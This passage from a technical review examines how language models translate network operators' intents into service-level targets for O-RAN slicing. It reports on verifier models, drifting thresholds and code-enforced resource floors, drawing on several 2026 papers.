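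Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested ten small models on requests to place services on servers. The best combination of model and prompt translated 87.9% of the valid requests without error. When a request was ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported, the model was supposed to return an empty list, but across all models and prompts, 43% of the answers to such requests contained requirements. Most often the model kept one part it could interpret and silently dropped the rest.

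The best combination rejected 191 of the 195 invalid requests. But when Ahmed and colleagues reworded the requests in the style of hurried notes or longer messages, the rejection rate fell in 15 of 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 percentage points. They recommend using ordinary code after the model to check its values and their consistency.

### Reviewing the translation

A second language model can compare the translation with the original request. In *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN*, Bimo, Lai and colleagues (2026) use one model to extract the operator's request and a larger one to look for errors and send back corrections. The result becomes a contract in a fixed format. Another program then uses past measurements to check whether the network can reach the requested target.

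In a test with 500 requests, this system made one error, compared with 16 for a single model whose output went straight to the network. Some of the 16 were correctly formatted but had the wrong meaning, so a format check would not have caught them.

Even a faithful translation of a request can harm a class that the request disadvantages or does not mention. In a simulated demonstration, an operator asked for a 20% cut in a broadband slice's throughput for ten minutes, then two minutes later asked to halve the throughput of a slice for simple devices for five minutes. The system reduced the second slice from 12 to 6 Mb/s as requested but discarded the first policy. When the second policy ended, the slice's PRB ratios stayed at their last values.

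Bimo and colleagues link each contract to existing policies so that the system can detect conflicts, but in the demonstration the new policy replaced the old one. Neither slice lost a guaranteed rate. If the first policy had been a guarantee, however, a later request about another slice would have removed it.

Operators could avoid much of this risk by keeping guarantees out of the written request. Code could instead read every current SLA from a register and add it to each template, whatever the model produced. The model's omission of a clause would then do no harm, although an error in the register still would.

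### When the interpreter lowers a guarantee

The Ericsson interpreter can also change a constraint after translating it correctly. In another example, the request is to maximise cell throughput and give streaming users at least 7 Mb/s "whenever possible". If users fall below this rate too often, a language model recommends raising the threshold, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. Code sets the size of the change and keeps the threshold between a fixed minimum and maximum.

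In one logged case, the system lowered the threshold from 7.00 to 6.92 Mb/s after 60% of recent measurements fell short of it. In a simulation, total throughput rose by 4.79% once these adjustments began, because the cell gave less capacity to users with poor signals.

This is a reasonable response to a request worded "whenever possible", but Demirel and colleagues suggest that the interpreter could also relax the 99.99% reliability target during long fades, and that target was requested as a guarantee. The limit on the number of changes resets with each new alert, so small reductions can add up. After 25 steps of 0.08 Mb/s, the 7 Mb/s threshold would be down to 5 Mb/s. The only rate the system protects is the fixed floor, so an operator would have to set that floor at the rate promised in the SLA. The system logs every change with its reason, so the operator can at least discover the reduction.

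### Floors that the model cannot lower

In *Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a commercial language model proposes a resource budget for each slice every few minutes. Code checks the proposal against a maximum for resources and a minimum for each SLA. If a budget breaks either limit, the system rejects the proposal, logs the rejection and uses a conservative default. In the two-class cell, with a floor of 10 PRBs for telemetry, the check would reject a proposal of 4 PRBs whatever reasons the model gave. But like any reservation in PRBs, the floor would be too low once telemetry's signal halved.

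He et al. simulated 12 radio cells with and without the language model, leaving the reinforcement-learned xApps below it unchanged. Their results for each slice show that no class did worse when another improved.

| Slice | Resource use, without and with the model | Delay of the slowest 1% of packets, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|
| eMBB | 68% and 61% | at least 18.0 and 15.0 ms |
| URLLC | 55% and 50% | at least 9.5 and 7.8 ms |
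| mMTC | 42% and 39% | at least 35.0 and 30.0 ms |

The cells had only 20 users between them, so the slices may seldom have competed for capacity. The paper does not report how many budgets the check rejected. If the model never proposed a budget below a floor, the results would have been the same without the check. Removing a different safeguard, which checks the risk and cost of each action before an xApp carries it out, increased energy use, control messages and the number of actions more than any other ablation did.

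### Priorities without a floor

Wang, Choi and Chen (2026), in *CoSlice*, let the language model adjust priorities and set no minimum for any slice. Each slice has a reinforcement-learned agent that requests PRBs. The agent tries to minimise

*z* × (SLA violation) + (1 − *z*) × (requested share of the cell's PRBs),

where the violation is the average fraction by which the slice misses its targets. A language model with 4 billion parameters reads a summary of recent performance and raises or lowers *z* for each slice. Code limits how far *z* can move at once, and keeps the previous value if it cannot read the model's answer. If the requests add up to more than the cell has, the system cuts them all in proportion, with the same risk to small slices as in PSASlicing.

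In a published example, all three slices started with *z* = 0.50. The eMBB and URLLC slices were missing their targets badly. The mMTC slice was doing much better but still had material violations in 16% of steps and received about 7% fewer PRBs than it requested. The model raised *z* to 0.60 for eMBB and URLLC and lowered it to 0.40 for mMTC, on the grounds that mMTC could safely save PRBs.

Under the formula, when *z* is 0.50, an agent gains by giving up 10% of the cell's PRBs if its violation grows by less than 10 percentage points. At 0.40, the limit rises to 15 points, and if later rounds lowered *z* to 0.20, it would be 40 points. A later report might lead the model to raise *z* again, but no rule requires it to.

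On an emulator with three slices, CoSlice reduced the average violation across slices by 19.4% compared with the best alternative. mMTC's worst violations became slightly more severe, but Wang and colleagues consider the gains for the other slices to outweigh this. Their average weights every slice equally, but one class's gain can still cancel another's loss, as with *REAL*'s reward. With six slices, mMTC was among the best-performing classes, while video on demand and interactive gaming lost some performance.

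The language model also contributed less than the training method. Adding it to independent slice agents reduced the average violation by 7.6% with three slices and 1.0% with six. Training the agents beforehand to respond to different values of *z* reduced it by a further 17.6% and 47.0%. The team did not test a simple rule that raises *z* for slices with large violations and lowers it for the others. In the published example, this rule would have made the same choices as the language model.

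CoSlice runs on ORANSlice, so an operator could set a minimum share for each slice. This could protect small classes while keeping CoSlice's priorities adjustable.
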